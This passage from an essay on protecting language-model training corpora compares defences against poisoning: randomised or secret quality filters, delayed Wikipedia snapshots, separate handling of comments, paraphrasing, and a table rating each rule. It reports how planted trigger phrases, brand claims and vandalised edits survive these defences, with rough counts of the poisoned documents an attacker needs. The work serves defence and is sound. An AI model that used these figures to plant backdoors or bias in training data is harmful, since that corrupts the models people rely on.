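A promise to use a randomised rule is hard to keep, because once authors have left their pages alone, the developer would do better to apply a sharp threshold to their honest scores. Braverman and Garg prove that an evaluator is tempted to switch in this way whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed one. Authors who expect the developer to switch will rewrite their pages after all. As a remedy, Braverman and Garg consider making the scores themselves noisier, which is easier to commit to than ignoring good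 information. A developer might do this by scoring a random excerpt of each page. Their results cover only a single score, and noise helps in some of their examples but not in general.

Random admission, like any uncertainty about the filter, favours producers who publish many versions of a page, at least if the filter makes a separate random draw for each version. The developer can instead make one draw for each source or each cluster of similar text, but drawing by source again rewards producers who create false identities.

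A developer could keep a fixed filter secret instead of randomising, but Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that secrecy can backfire. In their model, people arrive one at a time, and the evaluator learns after each decision whether it was right. People can't see the current rule, so they prepare for a weighted average of past rules, with each rule counting *γ* times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, the evaluator makes 1/(1 − *γ*) or *k* times as many mistakes as with a public rule, depending on the setting, where *k* is the largest number of different starting points from which people could arrive at the same final features. If *γ* is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

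This is because a public rule deters some authors from manipulating their pages. When authors can see that no rewrite they could manage will pass, they leave the page alone and the developer sees the original. If they have to guess from last year's filters, they may rewrite the page anyway, and the developer then can't tell which of the *k* possible originals it came from. Authors who study DCLM to prepare for an unknown filter behave much like the people in this model. But the theorem concerns worst cases and evaluators that don't randomise, and a developer seldom gets immediate feedback on a single page.

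Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, ask whether an evaluator that picks its rule at random should reveal its pick before people respond. If it keeps the pick hidden, the mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of decisions. If it reveals the pick, these extra mistakes need only grow with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many pages would lead to about ten times as many extra mistakes. In one of their algorithms, the evaluator occasionally announces that it will admit everything, so that nobody has a reason to change anything and it can learn from the original features.

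This is consistent with Braverman and Garg, because their evaluator already knows how quality depends on the score. A developer who knows its producers well could gain from hiding the draw, but one still learning about them would do better to publish each filter in advance and sometimes to collect a sample of pages it has promised not to filter.

### Snapshots and timing

Some manipulation needs to last only a few minutes. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and a snapshot can include a false edit that a volunteer hasn't yet removed. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit records that false edits could reach at least 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot if there were no other safeguards, such as bans and rate limits on editing. Of the other language editions they examined, 63% were more exposed than the English one, and the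 median estimate was 8.2%.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes two changes to how Wikipedia snapshots are made. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be copied. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so a malicious edit would still be live when its article is copied only about one time in ten (2.5/24). The second is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as much would remain in the snapshot.

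Both defences remove little useful text, though they make the corpus somewhat less current. An attacker's best response is to restore an edit each time an editor removes it, and both defences weaken against someone with enough false accounts to keep doing so. They protect least where there are few volunteers, as in articles with little activity and in small languages, and they do little against edits too subtle for an editor to notice.

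Waiting a day before collecting new text helps keep manipulated content out of a corpus on Wikipedia, where editors check changes and remove misleading ones. On most of the web nobody removes misleading pages, so the same delay does not filter out articles from a network like Pravda.

A different timing problem affects datasets that list web addresses and leave each user to download the content, because someone can change the content after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues recommend storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and discarding every file that no longer matches. This stops the substitution completely but can discard much of the dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those were unchanged. The rule would therefore discard 1.8 million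 images, most of which had presumably been changed in harmless ways, such as resizing. A corpus built from Common Crawl's archives avoids the problem because the archives store the pages themselves.

A developer can also compare snapshots of the same page. Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page as riskier if new comments appeared between two crawls, though they have not tested this check. A patient producer could respond by posting early and waiting. The rule would also flag every lively discussion along with the pages that contain planted comments.

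### Comments and rewriting

Current filters mostly score a whole page, so a planted comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. This may be why better wording doesn't help planted comments survive much more often. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed the filters, the share that survived did not rise significantly. Ordinary comments already on the pages survived slightly more often than planted ones (7.2% compared with 5.5%).

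They suggest that developers remove comments before extracting the text, or filter them separately. Removing all comments would push producers to pages of their own, where the developer can at least judge the source. But comments and forum posts contain much of what people without websites write, and DCLM even uses forum posts as examples of good text. Filtering comments separately would lose less of this writing, although a comment of a few dozen words contains little for a classifier to use. Site owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites at once.

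Rewriting is one of the few defences researchers have tried against planted text. In Graf and colleagues' test, a language model paraphrased pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia. The table gives the results for all four kinds of planted text.

| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger phrase attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
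| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition of a question | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed the unnatural strings because they add nothing to the meaning that a good paraphrase preserves. Taken at face value, a survival rate of 1.2% means that about 21,000 documents with random-character triggers would have to reach the rewriting stage for 250 to come out intact. However, the harmful answers survived in 70% of documents. A faithful paraphrase likewise keeps a brand claim, because the claim is part of the page's meaning.

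A developer that rewrites its corpus therefore gives producers a reason to switch from strange strings to plain persuasion. It must also drop the original pages, because they still contain the triggers. Filtering should come before rewriting, because Wikipedia style raises a page's FineWeb-Edu score, and rewriting first would give every producer that advantage without any effort. Rewriting would probably also reduce variety. If one model paraphrases everything, the corpus may lose dialect, humour and unusual ways of explaining things, which are more common in text by minorities than in text that already reads like an encyclopaedia.

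### Whether filtering still pays

Quality filters may become less useful as developers get more computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri and colleagues made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl. The mildest filter kept half of the tokens, and the full DCLM procedure kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as it helped, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text.

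The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computing power but the best with enough. Models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, while a model of 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do so. Adding documents made of random letters did large models little lasting harm, and adding documents with their words in shuffled order improved the results, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

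Unfiltered text takes longer to overtake filtered text when the corpus is larger. For a model with 1 billion parameters, training on unfiltered text overtook moderate filtering after about one pass through a corpus of 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Extrapolating to the 240 trillion tokens in their full pool, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without filtering would do better at around 10³⁰ computing operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite and ten times what one forecast they mention expects by 2030. If the trend holds that far, filtering to save computation should remain worthwhile for some years.

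The result from Mohri and colleagues is about junk, not manipulation. They expect false statements that look like good text to do harm at any scale, and give the example of a corpus that repeatedly calls Copenhagen the capital of France. To see how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model classify them. On astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. On world religions, 5.89 supported it and none contradicted it. But the crawls date from before 2023, and hardly anyone has a motive to publish false answers to astronomy exams. The proportions could be very different for topics where people do have a motive, such as a contested war or a brand of pump.

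Their weighted-share model also shows when a filter improves an answer. Let *P* be the share of relevant text that is right, and let *R* be the fraction of wrong text that the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right text that it keeps. After filtering, the share that is right becomes

*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*R*),

so the filter helps if *R* is below 1 and does harm if *R* is above 1. Suppose that 60% of the text about a pump is right. A filter that keeps 80% of the right text and 20% of the wrong text has *R* = 0.25 and raises the share to 86%. If the producers of the wrong text learn to write for the filter, it might keep 90% of theirs and only 60% of the rest. *R* is then 1.5, and the share falls to 50%. A quality filter that producers have learned to game can be worse than none.

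Dropping the filter would stop producers from gaming it, but it would also let every page in and so make flooding easier. A developer with enough computing power could stop filtering for style and keep only the rules aimed at manipulation, such as those on copies, sources and corroboration. Mohri and colleagues did not test that combination or study post-training, and they warn that poor data may harm other model designs more.

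### The rules compared

In the table, "experiment" includes measurements of existing data. "Proof" means a proof about a simplified model or simple arithmetic, since nobody has proved any of these results for language-model corpora. "Argument" means reasoning that nobody has tested.

| Rule | Flooding | Filter gaming | Rare triggers | False identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median with one report per source | Helps (argument) | No effect (argument) | Does not apply | Fails once one owner has a majority (proof) |
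| Cap per source | Helps (argument) | No effect (argument) | Helps if the cap is low (argument) | Fails if identities are free (proof) |
| Deduplication | Removes copies (experiment) but not paraphrases (argument) | No effect (argument) | Little effect if the surrounding text varies (argument) | Removes only matching pages (argument) |
| Grading whole clusters | Helps against paraphrases (argument) | Helps unless bad pages resemble good ones (argument) | Unclear | Helps, since ownership doesn't matter (argument) |
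| Corroboration | Helps (argument) | Helps (argument) | Helps (argument) | Fails if one owner runs the sites (argument) |
| Quality filter | Raises the cost of each page admitted (argument) | Style alone gets some pages in (experiment) | Missed optimised samples in fine-tuning (experiment) | No effect (argument) |
| Secret filter | No effect (argument) | Can backfire (proof) | Unclear | No effect (argument) |
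| Randomised filter | Backfires if it draws for each page (argument) | Helps if the developer keeps its promise (proof) | Little effect (argument) | Backfires if it draws for each source (argument) |
| Delayed or random snapshots | No effect on lasting pages (argument) | No effect (argument) | Help against brief edits on moderated sites (experiment) | Weaker against false accounts (argument) |
| Separate handling of comments | Helps on other people's sites (argument) | Helps, since comments no longer share the page's score (argument) | Helps on other people's sites (argument) | Little effect (argument) |
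| Rewriting | Keeps about two thirds of planted claims (experiment) | Unclear | Removes most artificial strings (experiment) | No effect (argument) |
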